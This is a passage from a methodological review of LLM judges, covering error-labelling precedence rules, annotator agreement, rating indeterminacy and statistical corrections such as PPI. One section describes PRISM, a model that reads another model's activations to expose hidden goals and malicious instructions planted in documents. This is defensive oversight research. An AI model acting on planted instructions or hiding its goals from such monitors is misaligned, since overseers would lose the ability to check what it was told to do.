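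Instruction-following failure has no category of its own. The closest error type, in the memory family, includes drifting away from the user's question. It also covers forgetting confirmed facts and misremembering names or amounts, so its count doesn't measure how often an agent failed to do what the user asked.

To check the system, three legal experts independently labeled samples of the checklists and the judge's decisions.

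| | Model agrees with experts | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist items | 94.22% | 91.00% |
| Judge decisions | 86.90% | 95.07% |

The checklists look reliable, but the judge's agreement with the experts is about eight points lower than the experts' agreement with each other. Disagreement among humans therefore explains less of the judge's error here than it might for industrial agents.

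Zhou and colleagues report no kappa. In the main results, the judge marked about 30% of the applicable legal error types as present in an average trajectory. If the judge and the experts each answered "yes" that often in the sample, kappa would be about 0.69, higher than any of the five kappas for industrial agents. But an average could hide the same kind of weakness, and the paper doesn't report the judge's recall, its false positive rate, or agreement by error type.

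The missing false positive rate matters because the judge answers many questions about each trajectory, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly answered "yes" 5% of the time, independently for each of 20 questions, it would find at least one error in 64% of flawless trajectories. Zhou and colleagues report that even the best agent had at least one hallucination in 89% of its trajectories, and that 68% of correct answers to objective questions came with at least one legal error in the trajectory. False alarms could account for a substantial part of both figures, although the agents probably do make many mistakes, especially since the benchmark favors questions that other models got wrong.

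The robustness checks also don't compare the seven prompts with a single prompt covering all 27 types, which would need fewer model calls. Splitting up the task is sensible, but its benefit over a single prompt remains unmeasured.

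## PRISM and other projects that rewrote their definitions and tie-break rules

Rewriting a judge's definitions takes no extra model calls, unlike splitting its task into several prompts. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting how well its judge agreed with people before and after such a rewrite.

PRISM is a model designed to infer what instructions another model received. It reads the other model's activations, the internal numbers computed as that model writes a response, and produces a bulleted list of instructions without access to the prompt. The aim is to expose hidden goals and malicious instructions planted in documents.

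A judge, Gemma-4-31B, compares PRISM's list with a list of the actual instructions in the prompt. It scores each real instruction as recovered, partly recovered or missed, and each of PRISM's bullets as grounded, hallucinated (an instruction that nobody gave) or uncertain.

The judge doesn't check whether the other model obeyed its instructions, so a missed instruction is a failure of PRISM's recall, not an instruction-following failure. But a single error can be both a missed instruction and an invented one, as when the user asks for at most 100 words and PRISM reports a limit of 500.

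### When a wrong number isn't a hallucination

The final version of the judge's prompt settles this overlap with a rule. The judge identifies the type of constraint a bullet describes, such as a length limit, and looks for a constraint of that type in the list of real instructions, the prompt and the model's response. If it finds one, the bullet is grounded, even if the number is wrong. The 500-word limit therefore counts only against recall. It would be a hallucination only if none of those places contained a length limit.

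This is in effect a precedence rule. It prevents one mistake from being counted twice, as intended, but it also makes the definition of "hallucination" very narrow. The prompt lists wrong names among the mistakes that don't count as hallucinations. If the user asked about the Golden Gate Bridge and PRISM reported a request about the Brooklyn Bridge, a judge could call the bullet grounded, because both are constraints on the subject. In one of the paper's examples, an invented goal about sports betting does count as a hallucination, though a judge could just as well treat it as a wrong topic. PRISM's reported hallucination rate of 2.0% therefore underestimates how often it reports something false.

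The rule also affected what PRISM learned, because Gressel and colleagues used the judge's scores as a training reward. A wrong guess at a detail carried no hallucination penalty and could still earn partial credit for recall, so the reward did little to encourage PRISM to leave out uncertain numbers.

### What the rewriting achieved

| Agreement on hallucination (kappa) | Before | After | New examples after the rewrite? |
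|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.532 | 0.746 | Yes |
| Gemma judge and settled human labels | 0.441 | 0.705 | No |
| GPT-5.5 and settled human labels | – | 0.760 | No |

Agreement between the two annotators started at 0.532, below the team's threshold of 0.70. The team then rewrote the guidelines to separate unsupported additions from acceptable paraphrases, implied constraints and small differences in wording. On a second set of examples, agreement was 0.746. The annotators discussed their remaining disagreements and settled on one label for each bullet.

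With its first prompt, the judge agreed with these settled labels at a kappa of only 0.441. The team rewrote the prompt to penalize unsupported goals, prohibitions, changes of scope and added conditions more explicitly, which raised kappa to 0.705.

The paper describes the changes in general terms and prints only the final prompt, so it is hard to tell which words made the difference. The rewrite was supposed to penalize changes of scope, such as reporting "never mention prices" when the user said only to leave prices out of the title. But the printed prompt lists wrong scope among the things that don't make a bullet hallucinated. Gressel and colleagues later merged this prompt with the one for recall, so the wording may have changed then.

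The human result is more convincing than the judge's because the annotators were tested on new examples, although those examples may also have been easier. The judge was tested on the same 113 bullets, from 18 reports, that had exposed the faults in its first prompt. Revising a prompt until it passes on one set of examples fits it partly to the quirks of that set. Gressel and colleagues report no test on new examples, so 0.705 probably overstates how well the judge would do on them.

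It is also imprecise. If half the bullets were hallucinations, the margin of error would be about 0.13 either way, and wider if they were rarer. One more disagreement would probably have put the judge below the threshold.

GPT-5.5 played no part in training PRISM, so its score of 0.760 is useful evidence that a different model can apply the definitions. But it was graded on the same bullets, and its lead over Gemma is only two or three bullets. On the same PRISM reports, GPT-5.5 put the hallucination rate at 5.1%, while Gemma put it at 2.0%. Both judges ranked PRISM and the two alternatives they scored in the same order, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than the rates.

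### A tie-break rule for human translators

People who grade translations faced the same problem before language models did the grading. In their standard scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error and give it a category and a severity. The most widely used version comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021).

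Under their guidelines, annotators who find several errors in one stretch of text "only need to indicate the one that is most severe". If the errors are equally severe, annotators choose "the first matching category listed in the error typology". The list begins with accuracy, followed by fluency, terminology, style and locale convention (the local format for dates, currencies and so on).

For example, if a phrase contains a major grammar mistake and a minor mistranslation, the annotator records the grammar mistake because it is more severe. If both mistakes are major, the annotator records the mistranslation because accuracy comes before fluency, which includes grammar.

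The rule applies to a stretch of text rather than a whole output, so it hides much less than Continual-NExT's rule. Under the guidelines, annotators mark errors as finely as possible, up to five in each segment, which is usually about a sentence long, so two mistranslated words count as two errors. Only the label "non-translation", for a segment too garbled to analyze, rules out every other label.

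Severity comes first because MQM's main output is a score. A major error adds 5 penalty points and a minor one adds 1, in almost every category. The exceptions are non-translations, which add 25, and minor punctuation errors, which add 0.1. The fixed order of categories therefore usually changes the breakdown by category but not the score. It can distort the score when a phrase has both a minor punctuation error and a minor style error. Fluency comes before style, so the annotator records the punctuation error, and the phrase gets 0.1 penalty points instead of 1.

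*Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) still uses this wording, repeating both parts of the rule in its instructions to annotators.

### How LLM judges use MQM

*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023), the best-known LLM judge based on MQM, leaves out the tie-break rule for errors that fit two categories. Its prompt gives GPT models a list of categories and three worked examples. It defines each severity (a major error, for instance, disrupts the flow but leaves the text understandable) but not the categories.

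Kocmi and Federmann found that their judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, used the "locale convention" category in a way they hadn't intended. It put 32% of all errors there and even flagged a correct translation that mentioned euros, perhaps because the source was in Czech and the Czech Republic doesn't use the euro. They removed the category instead of defining it.

About half of those errors then disappeared, and the judge moved the rest to other categories. Terminology errors rose from 17,379 to 290,490, which accounts for more than 60% of the errors that moved. Someone who saw only the two breakdowns might have thought that the translations had developed a serious terminology problem. The judge still ranked pairs of translation systems almost as accurately as before (78.4%, down from 78.6%), which shows that a judge can rank systems well even when its error categories mean very little.

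Later judges have mostly simplified the categories or dropped them. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) has three models vote on whether a translation contains an error and, if so, whether it is major. Unsupported additions, omissions and reversed meanings can all be major errors, and the vote doesn't distinguish between them. The Conference on Machine Translation has also replaced MQM in its main evaluation with a scheme that records each error's location and severity, but not its type.

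Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, kept the five main categories and added omission. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's F1 against human labels was 0.65 for severity and 0.37 for error type. Part of this gap is unavoidable because severity has only two options. They also had GPT-4o rate severity from 1 to 5 and discarded errors rated 1 or 2, because the models they tested reported more errors than people did.

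Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) ran the strongest test of judges on the full list of categories, reported in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. For one set of translations, they gave four models the instructions that Freitag and colleagues had written for people, presumably including the tie-break rule. An error counted as a match only if the two annotators gave overlapping text the same category or severity.

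| F1 | Two people | Best judge and people | Worst judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Any major error | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Any minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

"Addition" means information that isn't in the source, so it is the category closest to hallucination. People agreed poorly on it, and the judges did worse. The best judges nearly matched people on major errors but were only about half as good on minor ones. So a rule that puts severity first should work reasonably well when one of two faults is clearly major.

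No tie-break rule could raise these numbers much, though. The F1 between two people was only 0.51 even when category and severity didn't have to match. They often disagreed about which words were wrong, and a rule for choosing between two labels helps only after they agree that a phrase has an error.

### Choosing the label by cause

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied why models do worse when a question is given as a picture of text rather than as ordinary text. They sorted 4,195 errors into seven categories, plus one for miscellaneous cases. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories, and people reviewed them.

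Each error gets exactly one label, and under the guidelines, annotators classify the root cause, not its symptoms. For example, if an arithmetic mistake leads to a false answer, the label is "calculation", not "factual".

The prompt for classifying errors leaves out this principle and has more specific rules. One rule reverses Continual-NExT's by letting an annotator use the "format" label only if the answer's content is correct. A full sentence that names the wrong author therefore can't be a format error under this prompt, though it would be an instruction failure in Continual-NExT.

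Sun and colleagues' main finding depends on these categories. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors with ordinary text and 16.7% with images, and format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of reasoning and factual errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that models still have the knowledge and logic they need but skip the intermediate steps when given an image.

To check the labels, they sampled 50 errors and compared three sets of labels: one agreed on by two human experts, one from GPT-5.2 and one from Claude Opus 4.5.

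| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| People and GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| People and Claude | 81.8% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 79.5% | 0.64 |

These percentages can't come from 50 errors, because each would then be an even whole number. They are consistent with 44 errors (33, 36 and 35 matches), so six seem to be missing from the count.

The kappa of 0.57 is based on 44 errors, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.79. The sample is even less informative about single categories. At the rates in the full data, it would contain five to seven calculation errors and about three format errors, the two categories the main finding depends on. Because the two experts submitted one agreed set of labels, the check also doesn't show how often people disagree with each other.

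The prompt may have raised agreement artificially. It includes the claim that factual and reasoning errors make up about 90% of the total, which gives every annotator the same default. The claim also doesn't match the paper's results, where calculation and format errors alone account for 17% of errors with text and 25% with images.

A bigger problem is that a judge can identify a cause only if the output shows it. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 618 characters per response when given text and 32 when given images. In the paper's example, it solves a problem about hiking speed correctly from text, with full working, but from an image it replies only "12", when the answer is 6. It may have made an arithmetic mistake, misread a number or set up the problem wrongly. The prompt's rule is to label any error involving numbers "calculation", so a bare wrong number will usually get that label.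 With the working visible, some of the same errors might have been labeled "reasoning". The missing working could therefore explain part of the reported rise in calculation errors.

The paper has better evidence that short answers are the problem, and this evidence doesn't depend on the error labels. When Sun and colleagues trained this model to write out its working for images too, its accuracy on math problems presented as images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%.

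### Letting annotators answer "mixed" or "unclear"

An evaluator can also decline to choose. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) distinguishes three possible sources of wrong answers to questions about images: the visual evidence may be too weak, the model may have guessed from the question alone, or it may have identified the right objects but got the relations between them wrong.

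Their automatic method measures how the answer and the model's confidence change when the image is blurred or blank, or the question is altered. It doesn't use an LLM judge. To see whether the three sources made sense to people, they had three students label 200 answers. The students could choose one of the three sources, "mixed" if more than one was plausible and none was clearly dominant, "unclear" if they couldn't tell, or "no failure".

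All three students agreed on only 20.5% of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.236. After the team settled the disagreements, the labels were:

| Label | Answers |
|---|---|
| Confused relation | 71 |
| Guessed from the question | 20 |
| Weak visual evidence | 16 |
| Mixed | 2 |
| Unclear | 87 |
| No failure | 4 |

Offering "mixed" made almost no difference to the final labels. Few errors may have had two sources, though the low agreement suggests otherwise. Annotators may also tend to drop "mixed" when they settle their disagreements. If one chooses "weak evidence", another "guessed" and a third "mixed", they will probably discuss which source was the main one. Prakash and colleagues don't report how often the students chose "mixed" at first.

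Of the 87 answers labelled "unclear", 55 were correct, so the label does not always mean that an answer was ambiguous. The students' instructions were inconsistent about correct answers. One passage reserves "no failure" for them, while another tells annotators to use "unclear" if they see no sign of risk. The label also covers cases where the reference answer is wrong. The more useful figure is the share of "unclear" labels among incorrect answers, which the paper reports separately. Only 32 of those 140 answers, or 23%, were labelled "unclear".

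*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) has a similar "Other/Unknown" label for human annotators, to be "used sparingly". Separate labels for "fits no category" and "can't tell" would be better, because errors that fit no category call for a new one, while unclear cases call for more evidence.

### One answer, three labels

Severity, cause and fixed order can each give the same output a different label. Suppose a user supplies the document about the Golden Gate Bridge, which dates the start of work to January 1933 and the opening to May 1937. The user asks how many months construction took and wants only a number. The model replies:

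> 1937 − 1933 = 5 years, plus 4 months, so construction took 64 months.

The right answer is 52. The reply breaks an instruction by including more than a number. It contains a calculation error, because the difference between the years is 4. It also gives a total that contradicts the document, which makes the total a hallucination relative to that source.

| Ground for precedence | Why it decides the case | Label |
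|---|---|---|
| Severity | The false total is what would mislead the user | Hallucination |
| Cause | The bad subtraction produced the false total | Calculation error |
| Fixed order, with instructions first | The reply contains more than a number | Instruction-following failure |

Severity is the natural choice for an evaluator who cares about harm to users, but how severe an error is depends on who the user is. If a program reads the reply and expects only a number, the extra words could crash it, and the instruction failure becomes the worst fault. An evaluator might also consider the bad subtraction just as serious as the total it produced. The two errors would then tie, which is why MQM also needs a fixed order.

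Classifying errors by cause is the most useful way to choose a remedy. A calculator would have prevented this false total, but better document retrieval would not. But if the model had replied only "64", no judge could have known about the subtraction. A judge also can't use cause to choose between unrelated faults. The extra words neither caused the wrong total nor resulted from it, so Sun and colleagues need their separate rule that a wrong answer is never a format error.

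With a fixed order, a judge doesn't have to assess harm or guess at hidden causes, and two judges who find the same faults will always choose the same label. But the order is arbitrary and can greatly change the reported rates, as it did for the math problems in ReaLMistake.

"Mixed" would be accurate for this reply, but less useful to a developer than any of the three, because it doesn't identify which faults are present. A judge that lists every fault would also have to record severities and causes before readers could apply all three rules. If each output can have only one label, fixed order is the best default because other people can reproduce it. Labels based on cause are worth adding only for outputs that include the model's reasoning.

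## Checking a judge when two labels are right, and correcting its error rates

A fixed order makes labels reproducible only if the judge and the people checking it follow the same one. Otherwise they can find the same faults in an output and still choose different labels, which lowers the agreement score even though the judge made no mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. Rating indeterminacy means that a rater could reasonably give the same item more than one label.

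The paper compares forced choice, where raters must pick one label, with response sets, where they mark every label they find reasonable.

### How forced choice can favor a worse judge

Suppose an evaluator uses 100 faulty outputs to choose between two judges. Twenty outputs contain both an instruction-following failure and a hallucination, and the other 80 contain only one of them. People label those 20 "instruction failure". Judge A detects every fault but labels those 20 "hallucination". Judge B also detects both faults in those 20 and labels them as people do, but it mislabels 10 of the other 80.

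Under forced choice, judge A agrees with people on 80 of 100 outputs and judge B on 90, so B looks better. With response sets, A agrees on all 100 and B still agrees on 90.

The general argument concerns how people with the same opinions can give different answers. For a single output, let I be the share of raters who find only "instruction failure" reasonable, H the share who find only "hallucination" reasonable, and B the share who accept both. If a fraction *a* of the last group picks "instruction failure" when forced to choose, then

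share choosing "instruction failure" = I + aB

share choosing "hallucination" = H + (1 − a)B

The two observed shares sum to 1, so they supply only one independent number. I, H and B also sum to 1, which leaves two numbers unknown even if *a* is known. Many different mixtures of opinion therefore produce the same forced choices. The first version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* proves that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task offers a separate answer for each possible set, which here means adding "both".

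They also give a numerical example that works well for the bridge summary with the 1964 record. The judges' percentages come from running each judge many times on the same summary.

| | Only instruction failure | Only hallucination | Both reasonable | Pick when both seem reasonable | Forced choices (instruction / hallucination) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | Hallucination | 40 / 60 |
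| Judge C | 0% | 60% | 40% | Instruction failure | 40 / 60 |
| Judge D | 40% | 50% | 10% | Instruction failure | 50 / 50 |

Judge D's judgments of which labels are reasonable match people's exactly, even though its forced choices are off by 10 points. Judge C matches the forced choices perfectly but differs from people on which labels are reasonable. If the evaluator applies a label whenever at least half of the raters find it reasonable, people and Judge D would give the summary both labels. Judge C would label it just a hallucination, because it accepts "instruction failure" in only 40% of its runs.

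Guerdan and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for any two agreement measures unless one always rises when the other does. The proof doesn't show how often reversals happen.

A shared precedence rule would stop Judge A from losing points in the first example, but the labels still wouldn't show how many outputs had both faults. Adding a "both" option fixes the scoring and provides that count. For error labels, though, "both" can mean two separate faults, as in the paragraph with the 1941 date, or one fault that fits two definitions, as in the 1964 clause. An evaluator who wants to count faults should ask raters which they mean.

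### How much performance forced choice cost

The first version of the study tested five judges on 200 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Each rater had to choose only one label, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label, then measured how often each judge agreed.

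| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet matches people | Mistral Small matches people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude scored highest under every assumption on the usual test, agreement with the most common forced choice. If the true share is 30%, choosing Claude as the judge lowers agreement with people from 84% of comments to 55%, a relative loss of 34.5%.

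The experiment shows that the best judge depends on how the evaluator interprets ambiguous ratings, but not that Mistral Small is good at recognizing toxicity. Raising the assumed share can only change "not toxic" decisions to "toxic". For Mistral Small to go from matching 6% of the decisions to matching all of them, at least 94% of the decisions must have changed to "toxic", and Mistral Small must have already labeled those comments toxic. A judge that labeled every comment toxic would have done about as well.

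The researchers chose comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic, which also made the decisions unusually sensitive to the assumption. They defend the 30% figure by noting that Claude's answers implied 32% and Mistral Small's 44%. But the other three judges' answers implied 4% to 11%, and none of these figures measures what people would accept.

The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* is broader, with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In one example on its code page, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

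Response sets for an existing forced-choice dataset can be reconstructed reasonably well without relabeling every item. The estimate on the code page is that about 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings are enough. In the simulations from the first version, one rating per item on a task with an answer for every response set was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a task without such answers.

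### From the judge's rate to the true rate

Even a well-chosen judge misses some errors and flags some sound outputs, so the rate it reports usually differs from the true one. Its flags come from two groups, the faulty outputs it catches and the sound outputs it wrongly flags:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the gate judges in version 1 of FACTS Grounding, had a recall of 0.373 and a false positive rate of 0.163 on human-labeled responses. If those rates held, it would report the following for two models that each wrote 1,000 responses.

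| Responses that fail to address the request | Caught | Sound responses flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 37 | 147 | 18.4% |
| 400 (40%) | 149 | 98 | 24.7% |

One model fails four times as often as the other, but its observed rate is only about a third higher. The judge overstates the low rate and understates the high one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect judges generally have a crossover point where the two kinds of mistake cancel. For this judge, that point is a true failure rate of about 21%.

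Rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For an observed rate of 24.7%, the corrected rate is (0.247 − 0.163) ÷ (0.373 − 0.163) = 0.084 ÷ 0.21 = 0.40. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any sampling error by nearly five. With 1,000 responses, an observed rate of 24.7% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, which becomes about 13 points after correction. The formula can also give impossible rates, such as −6% if this judge flagged 15% of a sample. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0% and 100%.

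### Three categories

With more than two categories, a confusion matrix replaces recall and the false positive rate. Each column below shows how likely a hypothetical judge is to assign each label to outputs whose true category is the one in that column.

| Judge's label | True instruction failure | True hallucination | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction failure | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Hallucination | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
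| No error | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

If M is this matrix, *t* the list of true rates and *o* the list of observed rates, then

o = Mt, so t = M⁻¹o

Suppose 15% of outputs are instruction failures, 20% are hallucinations and 65% have no error. The judge would label 0.70 × 15 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.05 × 65 = 17.8% of outputs as instruction failures and, by the same calculation, 16.8% as hallucinations. Instruction failures would then appear more common than hallucinations, although they are actually less common. Multiplying the observed rates by the inverse matrix restores the right order.

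The correction works only if the judge treats the categories differently. If two columns of its confusion matrix were identical, no calculation could separate those categories, and if they were nearly identical, small sampling errors would cause large errors in the corrected estimates. This is a serious problem for instruction failures and hallucinations because judges often confuse them.

The categories also have to be mutually exclusive. Outputs with both faults need a fourth category, or the evaluator can ask two yes-or-no questions and correct each rate separately. Adding categories requires many more human labels because there are more error rates to estimate. Three categories have six error rates, while HAD's 11 error types plus "no hallucination" would have 132.

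### Confidence intervals for a corrected rate

A confidence interval has to include uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as about the observed rate. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for this. In terms of failures, with true rate *t*, observed rate *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + t²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/m₀] ÷ (r − f)²

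Here *n* is the number of outputs the judge graded, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers of faulty and sound outputs that people labeled. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when there are few labels.)

The FACTS gate's validation set has 150 faulty and 300 sound responses. If the true rate is 40% and the judge grades 1,000 responses, the margin with that set is about 23 points either way, for an interval of 17% to 63%. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of responses, the margin would fall only to 19 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human-labeled set.

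Ignoring these sources of error gives a narrower interval that usually misses the true rate. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except near the crossover point.

They also recommend labeling a few examples of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. When failures are rare, the false positive rate usually matters most because it applies to nearly all outputs. At a true failure rate of 10%, the variance formula implies that someone evaluating this gate judge should label about seven sound responses for every faulty one.

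But an evaluator who can label 450 responses could instead pick them at random from the model's outputs and count the failures directly, without a judge. If the true failure rate were 40%, the margin of error would be only 4.5 points.

According to Lee and colleagues, the correction formula beats direct counting only if the judge is accurate enough. Their condition means a judge that is equally accurate on faulty and sound outputs needs at least 85% accuracy when half the outputs are faulty, and 93% when a tenth are. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

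### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines direct counting with the judge's labels. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge labels that sample and all the others. The evaluator then subtracts the judge's average error on the sample from its overall rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all the other outputs − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

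If the judge flags 24% of the labeled sample, people flag 39% of it, and the judge flags 25% of the other outputs, the corrected rate is 25 − (24 − 39) = 40%. This method doesn't divide by a small number. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, as long as the labeled sample comes from the same population as the rest.

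A refinement called PPI++ starts from the failure rate in the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's failure rates on the outputs only it labeled and on the human-labeled ones. It gives this adjustment less weight if the judge is poor. The next table applies the published variance formulas to 450 randomly chosen human-labeled outputs and 10,000 others that only the judge labels. The true failure rate is 40%, and the better judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

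| Method | Margin with the FACTS gate judge | Margin with a better judge |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels only | ±4.5 points | ±4.5 points |
| Correction formula | ±19 points | ±3.0 points |
| PPI | ±5.3 points | ±2.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.4 points | ±2.5 points |

With the weak judge, 10,000 extra judgments narrow the margin of error by about a tenth of a point compared with human labels alone, and only if the evaluator uses PPI++. With the better judge, they nearly halve the margin. The correction formula does badly with the weak judge because it uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the labeled outputs were faulty.

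PPI needs changes when people label smaller units than the score covers. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people rate single documents but each score covers a whole query. A similar mismatch occurs when people label single claims but the score covers a whole response.

### When the labeled sample differs from the rest

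PPI can fail if the share of faulty outputs in the labeled sample differs from the share in the outputs being scored, even if the judge's recall and false positive rate stay the same. People rejected a third of the responses in the FACTS gate's validation set, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 23.3% of the set, 10 points too few. Suppose an evaluator used that set to correct scores for a new model with a true failure rate of 10%. With the same recall and false positive rate, the judge would flag 18.4% of the new responses. PPI would add 10 points and give 28.4%, while the correction formula would give the correct 10%.

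Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason. Labeled sets often contain extra errors so that evaluators can study the judge's mistakes, and teams reuse the sets because labels are expensive.

The formula still requires the judge to have the same recall and false positive rate on the labeled set and the new outputs, which often won't be true. Perplexity's decision model, for example, was much better at catching responses that broke several constraints than those that broke only one. If the failures in the labeled set were mostly severe and those in the new outputs mostly mild, the formula would use too high a recall and underestimate the failure rate.

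### When the judge treats two models differently

Comparing models is riskier because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Suppose two models both fail on 20% of requests, and the FACTS gate judge has a recall of 37.3% for both. Its false positive rate is 16.3% for the first model but 20% for the second, perhaps because the second model's style makes good answers look incomplete. The observed failure rates would be 20.5% and 23.5%. Correcting both with the judge's error rates for the first model gives 20% and 34%, so a difference of less than 4 points in the false positive rate produces a 14-point gap between models that fail equally often.

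Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro exam questions, which have known correct answers. Mistral Large judged whether each model's answer was correct. The table shows Gemma's accuracy lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Estimate | Biology | Math |
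|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's uncorrected lead | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, the formula with shared error rates made the judge's mistake much worse and gave a confident result in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

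Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, separately for each model. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against a shared correction. In math, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. A large difference in J is a good reason to reject a shared correction, but a small difference isn't enough to justify one.

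Fiedler also asks evaluators to report the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, whether they corrected their scores, how many labels they used, and whether the models shared those labels. If the checks look bad, the remedy is to weaken the claim, not to pick the method with the most favorable result.

Fiedler prefers PPI++ and Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula, mostly because they consider different situations. PPI++ is better if people can label a random sample of each model's outputs. If the team has only an old labeled set with a different share of errors, the older formula is better, but the team should first label some new outputs to check that the judge's error rates still hold.

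Neither method can correct the human labels. Guerdan and colleagues point out that PPI depends on the same forced-choice ratings they criticize. If people label every output with both errors "instruction failure", even an accurate correction will leave the hallucinations in those outputs uncounted.
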